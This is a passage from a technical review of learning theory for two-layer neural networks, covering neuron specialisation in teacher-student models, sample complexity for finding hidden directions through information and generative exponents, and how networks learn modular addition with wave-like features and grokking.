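The rising error might be a consequence of specialisation, or of the wider output range of a student with more erf neurons. To test both explanations, Goldt and colleagues studied linear networks, which do not specialise and whose range does not depend on the number of neurons. With all output weights fixed at 1, the final error is

ε ≈ ησ²(L + M)/(4 − 2η(L + M)).

It still rises with L, so neither explanation is necessary. A linear network's output depends only on the sum of its weight vectors, so extra neurons cannot represent anything new. The best student therefore has one neuron, whatever the size of the teacher.

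The ReLU results come from simulations. The error again grew in proportion to L, but the surplus neurons did not shrink to zero. Every student neuron kept some overlap with the teacher, because different numbers of ReLU neurons can easily represent the same sum.

| Activation | Student neurons, output weights fixed at 1 | Final error as K grows, output weights fixed at 1 | Final error as K grows, both layers trained |
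|---|---|---|---|
| erf | M match the teacher's, L shrink almost to zero | Rises | Falls |
| ReLU | All keep some overlap with the teacher's | Rises | Constant |
| Linear | No specialisation | Rises | Constant |

Goldt and colleagues suggest that linear and ReLU students gain less from training both layers because the denoising solution requires specialisation, and these students do not specialise. Linear students did better with output weights frozen at 1/K than with both layers trained. The solution with frozen output weights is also a fixed point of training both layers, but gradient descent did not reach it from small random initial weights.

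### How abruptly neurons specialise

In a second line of work, researchers study typical students with low training error, without following the course of training. They assign each setting of the weights a probability proportional to exp(−βE), where E is the total training error and a larger β favours lower errors. They then examine how typical students change with the amount of data instead of with training time. These students are unspecialised when there are few examples per weight and specialise when that ratio exceeds a critical value.

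In Afanah and Rosenow (2026), *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, the critical number of examples per trainable weight is

ν_c = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2,

for a student and teacher with equally many neurons, a number that is large but much smaller than d. At β = 5 this is about 1.8, and it never falls below 0.57. Just above ν_c, the extra overlap between a student neuron and its matching teacher neuron grows continuously from zero, as √(ν − ν_c), where ν is the number of examples per weight.

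With sigmoidal activations such as erf, the overlap jumps at the transition when there are many neurons, and the unspecialised state can persist even when there is enough data for specialisation. *Phase transitions in soft–committee machines* (Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr, 1998) found that the transition is continuous for two neurons. With many examples, the error falls as 1/(2νβ) for both activations, so the choice of activation mainly affects when specialisation begins. The calculation assumes that typical students are statistically alike, and it does not predict how long gradient descent takes to find a specialised one.

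A student with many more neurons than input dimensions has more overlaps than weights, so the overlaps no longer simplify the problem. Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, replaced the overlaps with three averages that work for ReLU students of any width. They used an approximation exact only for small β and scaled the output weights as Richert and colleagues did. For teachers with far fewer neurons than input dimensions, the transition stayed near νβ = 2π whether the student was smaller than the teacher, larger than the teacher, or wider than the input, and extra neurons lowered the plateau only modestly.

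When the teacher's size was comparable to the input dimension, the sharp transition disappeared. With K = M = d, the error stayed at about 0.01 however much data there was. This result may reflect the choice of averages more than the network. One average measures how much of each student vector lies in the space spanned by the teacher vectors. If M = d, the teacher vectors span the whole input space, so this average equals 1 for both random and perfectly aligned students. The calculation also drops all terms above second order in the overlaps, and Afanah and Rosenow note that it becomes inaccurate once specialisation is well advanced.

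### Networks as wide as their inputs

In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) do find specialisation when the width k grows in proportion to the input dimension d. The student and teacher both have k neurons, their output weights are equal and frozen, and the labels are noiseless. Because the number of overlaps grows as k², the paper tracks their distribution instead of each one.

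The order of learning depends on the Hermite expansion of the activation, a sum of polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated for Gaussian inputs. The student learns the linear part of the teacher's function after about d/η examples and the quadratic part after about d²/η. At this point it has matched only the sum of the teacher's weight vectors and the matrix Σ w_i w_iᵀ. Many different sets of vectors have the same sum and matrix, so the overlaps between individual student and teacher neurons are still only about 1/√d. A kernel method with fixed features could also learn the linear and quadratic parts.

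Specialisation depends on the first non-zero term of degree 3 or higher. If its degree is r, the time to specialise at a fixed learning rate is about

k^(1+r/2) / (η (log k)^((r−2)/2)).

The degree r is 3 for erf and 4 for ReLU. If we ignore the logarithm, doubling both the width and the input dimension multiplies the time by about 5.7 for erf and by 8 for ReLU. Simulations with up to 560 neurons agreed with this scaling for r from 3 to 6.

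Zhou and colleagues first expected worse agreement, because the formula neglects the noise of training on single examples. They attribute the better result to what they call quadratic shielding, in which gradient descent keeps correcting the linear and quadratic parts and so removes much of the accumulated noise before it can disturb specialisation. For ReLU, this should allow a learning rate about 75 times larger. The derivation assumes that the corrections are perfect, but the measured drift of the overlaps supports the mechanism.

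The activation also determines whether the neurons specialise correctly. Beyond its linear term, ReLU has only even terms in its Hermite expansion, and these are the same for w and −w. A student neuron can therefore align with a teacher neuron or point in the opposite direction. Since the output weights are fixed, every student neuron must have the right sign, and ReLU students remained stuck with some neurons reversed. Students eventually aligned correctly with tanh, which like erf has only odd terms, and with ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU that has both odd and even terms. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Safran and Shamir in which a few extra neurons helped ReLU students avoid getting stuck, so surplus neurons can make training easier even where they increase the effect of label noise.

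Training on each example once resembles the training of large language models, which see most of their text only once or twice. But the theory does not yet cover noisy labels, trainable output weights or a student wider than its teacher, so it does not show whether the harm from extra neurons that Goldt and colleagues found persists at these widths.

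## Finding one hidden direction in high-dimensional data

Students with several teacher neurons to match can spend most of their training on a plateau. The search for a direction is easier to study when there is only one to find. Suppose the labels are

y = h(u·x),

where u is an unknown vector of length 1 in d dimensions, h is a function of one variable, and the coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussians. This is a single-index model. It is equivalent to a teacher with one neuron and an arbitrary activation h. In a multi-index model, the labels depend on a few such projections.

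*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows that about d examples are enough to find u by exhaustive search. Gradient descent may need many more, and the number depends mainly on h. "Overparameterised" here means having more neurons than hidden directions, although some of the calculations follow a single neuron.

### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

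The first few Hermite polynomials are

H₁(z) = z, H₂(z) = z² − 1, H₃(z) = z³ − 3z, H₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

They are uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian. For example, the average of H₁(z)H₃(z) is E[z⁴] − 3E[z²] = 3 − 3 = 0. We can write h as a sum of them,

h(z) = c₀ + c₁H₁(z) + c₂H₂(z) + …,

and the information exponent k is the lowest degree above zero whose coefficient is not zero. ReLU and the sigmoid have k = 1, because both have a linear part. The functions z² and |z| have k = 2.

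A small change to the target can change k. Since z³ = H₃(z) + 3H₁(z), the target z³ has k = 1. Subtracting 3z removes the linear part, so z³ − 3z has k = 3.

### The escape from a random start

Take a student with a single neuron σ(w·x), keep w at length 1, and let q = w·u be its overlap with the hidden direction. The projections w·x and u·x are then standard Gaussians with correlation q, and Hermite polynomials have a convenient property:

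E[H_i(w·x) H_j(u·x)] = j! qʲ if i = j, and 0 otherwise.

If b_j are the Hermite coefficients of σ, the average squared loss is therefore

L(q) = constant − 2 Σ j! b_j c_j qʲ.

Gradient flow moves w in the direction of steepest descent while keeping its length fixed, which gives dq/dt = −L'(q)(1 − q²). A random vector in d dimensions has an overlap of only about 1/√d with u, so the lowest power of q dominates at first:

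dq/dt ≈ C q^(k−1) (1 − q²), with C = 2k·k! b_k c_k.

For k = 1 the overlap grows at a constant rate from the start. For k = 2 it grows exponentially, and for larger k the growth is at first extremely slow. With C = 1 and d = 10,000, the overlap starts at 0.01 and takes the following times to become large:

| Information exponent k | Escape time | Escape time for d = 10,000 | Examples for online gradient descent | Examples for d = 10,000 |
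|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 | 1 | d | 10⁴ |
| 2 | ½ log d | 4.6 | d log d | 9 × 10⁴ |
| 3 | √d | 100 | d² | 10⁸ |
| 4 | d/2 | 5,000 | d³ | 10¹² |

These sample sizes ignore constants and some logarithmic factors. They come from *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), who proved that online gradient descent succeeds with slightly more examples than these sizes and fails with far fewer.

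For k ≥ 3, the number of examples needed grows faster with d than the escape time does, because each example also pushes the overlap in a random direction. With steps of size η/d, T examples correspond to a training time of ηT/d, and their random pushes add up to about η√T/d. This sum must not exceed the initial overlap 1/√d, so η can be at most √(d/T), and T examples give a training time of at most √(T/d). Setting this equal to the escape time d^((k−2)/2) gives T = d^(k−1).

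The search uses nearly all the data. Once the overlap is well above zero, about d more examples are enough for any k. For k = 3 and d = 10,000, that is about one in 10,000 of all the examples used. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, Ben Arous and colleagues used 90 million examples to learn z³ − 3z from a random start. A run that started with an overlap of 0.5 used 1.5 million examples and converged quickly.

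### When the signs are wrong

A frozen output weight a multiplies the constant C, so the sign of a matters. If k = 2 and C is negative, gradient descent pushes the overlap back towards zero and the neuron does not find u in any practical time. If all the output weights equal 1, every neuron could fail this way at once. With random signs, about half the neurons have a positive C.

If k = 1 and C is positive, a neuron that starts with a negative overlap passes through q = 0 and still aligns with u. For odd k of 3 or more, the initial overlap must also be positive, because a neuron that starts with a negative overlap slows down as it approaches q = 0. For even k, such a neuron can align with −u instead, which works equally well because the leading term is the same for z and −z.

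Higher-degree terms can also keep the neuron from aligning fully with the hidden direction. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the second-degree coefficients of student and target agree in sign but the fourth-degree coefficients do not. The loss is then −q² + q⁴ plus a constant, which has its minimum at q = 1/√2, so the neuron stays at an overlap of about 0.71.

### Why fixed features need more data

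Kernel methods and random features avoid this search because their features are fixed, but they need more examples. With about dᵖ examples, a network with random, untrained features can learn only the part of the target of degree p or lower. *How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) summarises the line of work behind this result, which includes *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019).

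Counting coefficients makes the limit plausible. Random features treat all directions alike, so they cannot exploit the target's dependence on only one. To learn a cubic function in 100 dimensions, they have to determine the coefficients of 171,700 cubic terms, whereas the hidden direction u has only 100 coordinates.

The target z + H₃(z) in 10,000 dimensions has a linear part, so k = 1, and gradient descent finds u with on the order of 10⁴ examples. It then only has to fit a function of one variable, which is easy whatever its degree. Fixed features also learn the linear part with about 10⁴ examples, but need about 10¹² for the cubic part.

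The advantage is much smaller if the target has no low-degree part to reveal the direction. For the pure target H₃(z), online gradient descent needs about d² examples and fixed features need about d³. Feature learning therefore helps most when a low-degree part of the target reveals the direction that the higher-degree part also depends on.

### One large step

A two-stage method makes this advantage easy to analyse. First we freeze the outer layer and take a single large gradient step on the inner layer. Then we freeze the inner layer and fit the outer one by linear regression.

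If the network's output starts near zero, the first step moves neuron r by an amount proportional to

a_r (1/n) Σ y_i σ'(w_r·x_i) x_i.

In high dimensions w_r is nearly perpendicular to u, so σ'(w_r·x_i) is almost independent of the label. For labels with mean zero, we can replace it by its average b₁, and the update becomes

Δw_r ∝ b₁ a_r β, with β = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i.

Every neuron moves along the same vector β, by a distance that depends on the neuron's frozen output weight. The vector β is a linear estimate of the target, and its average is c₁u, so one step finds u only if the target has a linear part.

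For example, with y = z + (z² − 1)/√2 and four examples per dimension, the part of β along u has length about 1. The random part has squared length E[y²]d/n, which is 2/4, so the overlap between β and u is 1/√1.5, or about 0.82. The neurons then respond to u·x with different strengths, and the regression can combine their outputs into a non-linear function of u·x.

Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues proved that one gradient step with about d examples can learn only a single direction, even if the target depends on several. Learning more in one step takes at least about d² examples. A direction whose lowest-degree term has degree k can require dᵏ examples, more than the d^(k−1) that online gradient descent needs. But a single step computes an average over the examples, so many machines can compute it in parallel.

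They compared two targets, z₁ + z₁z₂ and z₁ + z₂z₃, where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are projections on perpendicular directions. For both targets, one step finds the first direction. This greatly reduced the test error for z₁ + z₁z₂ compared with random features, because z₁z₂ is linear in z₂ when z₁ is fixed, and even random features can learn a linear function. The step did not help for z₁ + z₂z₃, because knowing z₁ makes z₂z₃ no easier to learn.

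### The staircase

Later steps can use the directions already found to find new ones. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂, the first step misses the second direction because E[y z₂] = 0. After that step, the neurons respond to z₁, so the next gradient also contains averages such as E[y z₁z₂], which equals 1, and the second step finds the second direction. If we add z₁z₂z₃ to the target, a third step finds the third.

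Targets of this kind have the staircase property, which means that each new direction appears linearly once we know the earlier ones. Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues proved that a few large steps with about d new examples each are enough to learn these directions. The target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ lacks the property because z₂ and z₃ appear only as a product even when we know z₁, so the network has to find both at once.

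The leap exponent measures the largest such jump. It is 1 for a staircase and 2 for z₁ + z₁z₂z₃. For online gradient descent, it replaces k in the sample sizes given earlier. A direction with a leap above 1 can't be learned in any fixed number of steps with only about d new examples per step.

The loss may not reliably show whether the network is learning directions. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, trained both layers of ReLU networks from small initial weights. One target was the product of z₂ and a smooth variant of ReLU applied to z₁. Within 200 updates, a measure of alignment between the network and the two-dimensional target subspace rose from 0.028 to 0.986, while the loss hardly changed.

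To test whether the new features were useful, Kumar refitted the output weights on copies of the network. The refitted error fell from 0.829 at the start to 0.455 after 200 updates. Small weights can turn towards the right directions while the network's output is still too small to affect the loss, so the features can improve before the loss does. Kumar's theorems cover a different family of targets and assume exact averages over all inputs, so they do not establish how many examples such learning requires.

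### Two steps on the same examples

The results on online gradient descent assume that every step uses new examples. In practice, training often reuses examples, and this changes which directions the network can find.

Moniri and Hassani calculated what a second step adds when the numbers of neurons, inputs and examples grow in proportion. They use step sizes of m^α₁ and m^α₂, with both exponents below 1/2. The second step then adds

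⌊α₂ / (1/2 − α₁)⌋

new directions to the weights, up to a limit set by the degree of the activation. (The brackets mean rounding down.) With α₁ = 0.3 and α₂ = 0.4 it adds two. If α₁ + α₂ is below 1/2 it adds none, and two steps on the same examples have the same effect as one longer step.

These new directions have the form

β_j = (1/n) Σ y_i (ŷ_i)ʲ x_i, where ŷ_i = β·x_i

is the linear prediction after the first step. They need not have anything to do with u. Whether they do depends on whether the second step uses the same examples.

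Consider the target H₃(z), which has no linear part. With new examples, ŷ_i is unrelated to u, and all the β_j are perpendicular to u on average. With the same examples, x_i has already contributed y_i x_i/n to β. Since x_i·x_i is about d, the prediction ŷ_i contains the term (d/n)y_i, a trace of the example's own label. The direction β₂ then contains a multiple of

(1/n) Σ y_i³ x_i.

The label H₃(z) has no linear correlation with z (E[z H₃(z)] = 0), but its cube does (E[z H₃(z)³] = 324). Using the examples twice therefore has the same effect as transforming the labels.

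Moniri and Hassani tested this with 14,000 input dimensions, 40,000 examples and 20,000 neurons, so the inner layer had 280 million weights. After two steps on the same examples, one of the leading directions of the weight matrix aligned with u. When the second step used new examples, none of the leading directions aligned with u.

In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) had already found this effect in narrow networks. They call it hidden progress, because after the first step the weights still have no overlap with u, but the neuron's response to each training example already depends on that example's label. With 5,000 dimensions and 15,000 examples, a single ReLU neuron gained a clear overlap with u for H₃ in two steps. Their theorem also disproved a conjecture that reuse could not reduce the number of examples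 below about d^(k/2).

Reuse didn't help with H₄. This function is even, so x and its mirror image along u have the same label. E[T(y)z] is therefore zero for every transformation T of the label, and no fixed number of steps with about d examples finds the direction.

The same obstacle explains the plateau of the soft committee machine. If the target is σ(z₁) + σ(z₂), swapping the two teacher neurons leaves the labels unchanged. In a few steps, training can find the sum of the two teacher directions but not their difference, which the student needs in order to specialise.

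### The generative exponent

If training can transform the labels, the information exponent is no longer the right measure of difficulty. Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent k* as the smallest information exponent obtainable by replacing y with some function T(y). It can never exceed k, and it is often much smaller:

| Target | Information exponent k | Generative exponent k* |
|---|---|---|
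| H₃(z) | 3 | 1 |
| H₄(z) | 4 | 2 |
| z multiplied by independent Gaussian noise | infinite | 2 |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 |

The function z² exp(−z²) is even and its second-degree coefficient is zero, so its information exponent is 4. Its generative exponent is also 4, so transforming the label does not help.

In the third row, the label is positive or negative with equal probability whatever z is, so its average gives no information about the direction. The average of its square is z², which determines the direction up to sign. For every polynomial h, k* is at most 2, and it equals 2 only if h is even.

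Damian and colleagues proved that two broad classes of efficient algorithms need about d^(k*/2) examples when k* is above 2, though for one class the bound rests on a standard conjecture. They also give an algorithm that succeeds with that many. For k* = 4 and d = 10,000, this is about 10⁸ examples, whereas exhaustive search would need only about 10⁴. The bounds do not cover every algorithm, and lattice-based methods need fewer examples for some noiseless periodic targets.

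A small generative exponent does not guarantee easy learning either. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) finds that, even when this exponent is small, strong label noise can create a large gap between what can be learned from the data in principle and what efficient algorithms can learn. The same mechanism can delay specialisation in committee machines.

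### How many examples per dimension?

Exponents describe how the number of examples grows with d, but not the constant in front. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) calculate this constant for two-layer networks with fixed output weights, trained on the whole training set at every step.

In their analysis, training has two phases. In a fixed number of steps, the network learns the easy directions, those that some transformation of the labels reveals linearly. Along the remaining hard directions the gradient is almost zero, so the network can move along them only if the loss curves downwards there. The curvature depends on the matrix

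(1/n) Σ g_i x_i x_iᵀ,

where the number g_i depends on the label y_i and the network's current response to x_i. If g_i tends to be lower for examples with a large projection on u, the loss curves downwards along u. With too few examples, random variation hides this effect. Above a critical value of n/d, the matrix has a separate negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with u.

The main example is the target y = (u·x)², with a single student neuron. GeLU is a smooth version of ReLU, and the "Quad" activation is close to z² near zero and levels off at 9.

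| Method | Examples needed per input dimension |
|---|---|
| Best efficient algorithm | 0.5 |
| Quad neuron, random start | about 3.6 |
| GeLU neuron, random start | about 6.0 |

In simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, the success rate rose sharply near both predicted values. The neurons need more data than the best algorithm because their loss and activation determine the g_i, whereas the algorithm can use the most informative function of the labels. Starting the GeLU neuron from that algorithm's estimate cut the number of examples needed to about a fifth.

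The first phase also makes the second harder. For GeLU, the critical value rises from about 4.35 at random initialisation to 5.85 after ten steps. During these steps, the neuron partly fits the training labels without learning anything about u.

In very wide networks, each neuron has its own critical value, and the lowest one determines when the network can start learning the hard directions. Extra neurons with different biases or output weights can therefore help if one of them has a lower critical value than the rest.

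The two phases also produce grokking, in which the test error falls much later than the training error. In 5,000 dimensions, a GeLU neuron learned nothing with 5 examples per dimension. With 10, it found the direction after about 300 steps, and with 15, after about 100. With 50, it learned quickly, and the gap between training and test error almost disappeared.

Montanari and Wang proved when the negative eigenvalue appears. Their claim that gradient descent then follows the corresponding eigenvector to the hidden direction, in a number of steps of order log d, is unproved and rests on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

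### Inputs with structure of their own

All these results assume that the inputs are isotropic, or vary equally in every direction, but real inputs are not. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (Cornacchia and Massoulié, 2026) cites estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary along only about 15 dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images along about 50. Because the sample sizes above depend on the input dimension d, they may greatly overstate the difficulty of real tasks.

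In this setting, the input coordinates fall into N clusters. Each cluster has a hidden variable s_i, equal to +1 or −1, and every coordinate in the cluster is a noisy copy of it. The label can be any function of the hidden variables. For example, a cluster can be a group of genes under common control.

With isotropic inputs, a random weight vector has an overlap of only about 1/√d with the hidden direction. Here, the signal adds up across the many coordinates in a cluster. If the weights have variance 1/d and the signal in each coordinate does not shrink as d grows, s_i contributes a term of order 1 to w·x at initialisation. The neurons therefore respond to the hidden variables before training, so training does not need a long search to find them.

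Cornacchia and Massoulié proved that the network then learns the target from a number of examples proportional to (log d)², using one gradient step on the inner layer followed by training of the outer layer. Increasing d from 1,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies this number by only four. They also cite earlier work showing that, for Gaussian inputs, extra variance in one direction greatly reduces the number of examples needed if that direction is aligned with the target.

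The theorem requires a fixed number of clusters, none of them much weaker than the others. It also assumes a polynomial activation of degree at least 2ᴺ, where N is the number of hidden variables. For ten hidden variables, the degree must be at least 1,024, and no commonly used activation resembles such a polynomial.

Real datasets also contain many similar examples. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues argue that on such data, training on each example once may behave like training with reuse, because a later example can be similar enough to an earlier one to carry some information about its label. If so, the information exponent overstates the difficulty of real tasks even when each example is used only once. Their proof assumes independent Gaussian inputs, so this remains a conjecture.

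## Learning modular addition with waves

In the previous section, the hidden direction was random, so a trained neuron's weights had no structure beyond pointing in that direction. Arithmetic tasks give the weights a much more definite structure. The standard example is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers a and b and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2.

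The network usually receives each number as a one-hot code, a list of p entries with a 1 in the number's position and zeros elsewhere. This code doesn't show that 4 lies between 3 and 5. The network returns p scores, one for each possible answer c, and its answer is the c with the highest score. There are only p² possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can train on some of them and test on the rest.

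Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks trained this way can fit all their training pairs while failing on the others, then start to answer the others correctly after much longer training. This was the first report of grokking, the delay that the previous section described for a single neuron. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues and, separately, Gromov found that the weights of trained networks had become waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that these findings explain how a trained network adds but not why gradient descent produces waves.

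All the studies of small networks in this section train the outer layer as well as the inner one. Each neuron has p output weights, one for each possible answer, and the method of addition depends on these weights forming a wave too. "Overparameterised" here means having more neurons than the task needs.

### Adding with cosines

Take a neuron with quadratic activation, input weights u_a and v_b for the two numbers and output weight w_c for answer c. It adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the score of c. Suppose its weights are waves of a single frequency,

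u_a = cos(ωa + s), v_b = cos(ωb + t), w_c = cos(ωc + s + t),

where ω = 2πk/p for some whole number k, and s and t are phases that shift the waves sideways. With A = ωa + s and B = ωb + t, squaring the sum gives

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B).

The last term depends only on a + b. Multiplying it by the output weight gives

cos(A + B) w_c = ½ cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ½ cos(ω(a + b + c) + 2s + 2t).

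The first part is largest when c is the correct answer, and it does not depend on the phases. Every other part of the neuron's output depends on s or t, so these parts cancel when the network sums neurons with suitably spread phases. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) shows that six neurons per frequency are enough.

A single frequency gives only a broad peak. For p = 23 and k = 1, if the correct answer scores 1, its neighbours score 0.96. Summing the scores from all 11 distinct frequencies gives the correct answer a total of 11 and every wrong answer −0.5.

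Trained networks come close to this design. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained 512 ReLU neurons on all pairs for p = 23. Each neuron learned one frequency, the neurons together covered all 11, and the phases spread evenly. Their network uses the same input weights for both numbers, so s = t, and the terms in 2A and 2B no longer cancel. For 3 + 5, theory therefore predicts the highest peak at the correct answer, 8, and two peaks half as high at 6 and 10.

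Activations other than ReLU can also work, provided they have an even part. When He and colleagues replaced the ReLU after training, the network still answered every pair correctly with |z| or z², but accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with z or z³. ReLU is the sum of z/2 and |z|/2, and the z/2 terms cancel across neurons. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks with different activations. Quadratic and ReLU networks generalised well with suitable weight decay, but networks with tanh, an odd function, did poorly on test pairs.

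The same waves can appear inside larger models. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a neuron in the second layer of a model trained on compositional arithmetic responded to pairs of numbers almost exactly as Gromov's formula predicts.

### Learning from very small weights

Kunin and colleagues describe how training finds such features when all the weights start close to zero. They write α for the scale of the initial weights. A large α gives the lazy regime, α = 1 gives the mean-field scaling, and their theory concerns α far below 1. Their method, alternating gradient flows, replaces the training process with two alternating steps.

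At any time, some neurons are active and the rest are dormant, with weights so small that they hardly affect the output. At the start all of them are dormant. Let r(x) be the residual, the part of the label that the active neurons have not yet fitted. The utility of a dormant neuron with weights θ is

U(θ) = E[r(x)·f_θ(x)],

where f_θ(x) is that neuron's contribution to the output. Utility is high if the neuron's response matches what is still missing.

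In the first step, every dormant neuron climbs its own utility. Neurons affect one another only through the residual, and dormant neurons are too small to change it, so each moves as if the other dormant neurons were absent. For modular addition with quadratic activation, multiplying all of a neuron's weights by a factor q multiplies its output by q³. If ℓ is the length of its weight vector and θ̄ its direction, then

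dℓ/dt = 3ℓ² U(θ̄).

The direction turns towards higher utility at a rate proportional to ℓ. While ℓ is small, the direction changes much faster than the length, so features can form before the loss changes, as they did in Kumar's experiments with small initial weights.

A neuron becomes active when its length reaches about 1. Integrating the equation shows that this jump time arrives when

3 ∫ U(θ̄) dt = 1/ℓ(0) − 1.

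If the utility is constant, ℓ takes about ten times as long to grow from 0.01 to 0.1 as from 0.1 to 1. The loss therefore stays almost flat for a long time, as on the plateaus of the soft committee machine, and then drops abruptly.

In the second step, the active neurons adjust together until they can reduce the loss no further. This changes the residual, and therefore the utility that the remaining dormant neurons increase. The two steps repeat until no dormant neurons remain or the loss reaches a local minimum.

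### Three waves in order of strength

To give the frequencies different strengths, Kunin and colleagues replace the one-hot code with a template, a fixed list of p numbers. They represent each number a by shifting the template cyclically by a places. The network receives the template shifted by a and the template shifted by b, and must return the template shifted by a + b. Any template is a sum of waves, and the size of each wave's Fourier coefficient measures its strength.

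In this setting the utility is a sum over frequencies. Each term multiplies the amplitudes of the neuron's three weight vectors at one frequency by the cube of the template's strength there. If a neuron's weights have fixed length, the utility is highest when they are all in the strongest wave. Even when two waves are equally strong, splitting the weights equally between them gives 0.71 times the utility of choosing one. Kunin and colleagues prove that the utility has no local maxima except where all the weights are in the strongest wave, so almost every starting direction leads to the strongest remaining wave.

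The example uses p = 20, a network of 18 neurons, and a template made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. A wave of strength S contributes S²/p to the loss until the network learns it. The maximum utility grows as S³, so halving the strength multiplies the shortest possible waiting time by 8.

| Wave learned | Strength | Loss before | Loss after | Earliest possible jump, relative to the first |
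|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6.56 | 1.56 | 1 |
| Second | 5 | 1.56 | 0.31 | 8 |
| Third | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 64 |

Gradient descent learned the strongest wave first, so after the first drop the network returned correctly shifted copies of that wave alone. Each later drop added finer detail. By the end, the neurons had divided into groups by frequency, with different phases within each group.

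### What the theory proves

Kunin and colleagues prove that their two-step procedure matches gradient flow as the initial weights shrink to zero, but they prove this only for diagonal linear networks. Such a network multiplies each input coordinate by a coefficient, which is the product of two trainable weights, and adds the results. When the initial weights are small, the network learns one coefficient at a time, and the procedure correctly gives the order of these jumps and when each one happens.

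For modular addition, they prove which weights maximise the utility and how far a group of neurons on one frequency can reduce the loss. They also prove that the neurons in such a group keep their frequency as they grow. But the analysis assumes that several neurons activate together, whereas the procedure activates one at a time. The formula for the jump time also assumes that neurons turn to the best direction immediately. With three factors in each neuron's output, turning takes up a substantial share of the time before a jump, however small the initial weights are, so the formula gives only a lower bound. The evidence that the whole sequence matches gradient descent comes from simulations.

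*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to longer sums and to any finite group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle. Irreducible representations, the smallest building blocks of the group's actions, take the place of frequencies. Kunin and colleagues proved that neurons keep their frequency in modular addition, but for general groups Marchetti and colleagues only assume that newly active neurons stay aligned with one irreducible representation.

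A two-layer network needs many more neurons to add longer sums. For p = 20, the construction by Marchetti and colleagues uses 60 neurons to add two numbers and 56,320 to add ten. A recurrent network adds one number at a time, so its width does not need to grow with the length of the sum. They constructed this solution by hand and found partial signs of it in trained networks, but they have not proved that gradient descent finds it.

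### How a neuron settles on a frequency

With one-hot codes every frequency is equally strong, so strength cannot decide which one a neuron learns. He and colleagues trace the choice to the neuron's random initial weights, which contain a little of every frequency. For one frequency, let α be the amplitude in the input weights, β the amplitude in the output weights, and D the misalignment, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. While all weights are small,

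dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D, dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

dD/dt ≈ −p(4β − α²/β) sin D.

Each of these equations involves only one frequency and one neuron. Amplitudes grow fastest when D is near zero, and larger amplitudes make D shrink faster, so a small initial advantage grows quickly.

Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned with α = √2 β, and their output amplitudes β start at 0.011 and 0.010. Each amplitude then follows dβ/dt = 2pβ². When the larger reaches 1, the smaller is only about 0.1, so the ratio between them has grown from 1.1 to about 10. The approximation is no longer accurate at that size, but the lead develops earlier. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

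Overparameterisation helps because, with many neurons, random starting weights spread the winning frequencies and phases widely enough for the unwanted terms to cancel. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for finite groups in general, each neuron almost surely converges to a single irreducible representation under a projected form of gradient flow.

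### Grokking in three stages

The results above concern training on all p² pairs, so there is no test set and no grokking. To study grokking, He and colleagues trained on 75% of the pairs for p = 23 and added weight decay. They identified three stages.

1. **Memorisation.** Reducing the training loss dominates, and the weights grow quickly. Several frequencies grow within each neuron, which gives an untidy solution that fits the training pairs. The network treats (3, 5) and (5, 3) identically, so it also answers a test pair correctly if the reversed pair is in the training set. It fails on the other test pairs.
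2. **Fast generalisation.** The leading frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the others. The test loss falls sharply.
3. **Slow refinement.** From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%.

Measurements of weight size, phase alignment and how strongly each neuron concentrates on one frequency support this account. It is still an interpretation of experiments, because the proofs cover only early training on the complete set of pairs.

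Wang and colleagues offer a simple reason why weight decay is selective. If a frequency has the same amplitude z in all three of a neuron's weight vectors and the phases are aligned, their equations become

dz/dt = Cz² − λz,

where λ is the strength of weight decay and C a positive constant. The amplitude grows if it starts above λ/C and shrinks if it starts below. In their experiments most neurons shrank almost to zero, and those that grew concentrated on one frequency.

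The experiment used p = 113 and 2,000 neurons, with random labels on 10% of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the network fitted every training label but got the test pairs wrong. With weight decay λ = 0.0001, it fitted the random labels and also classified nearly all test pairs correctly. With λ = 0.0005 it generalised well but no longer fitted the random labels, and with λ = 0.001 training failed. So the network can both memorise exceptions and learn the rule, but only within some range of weight decay.

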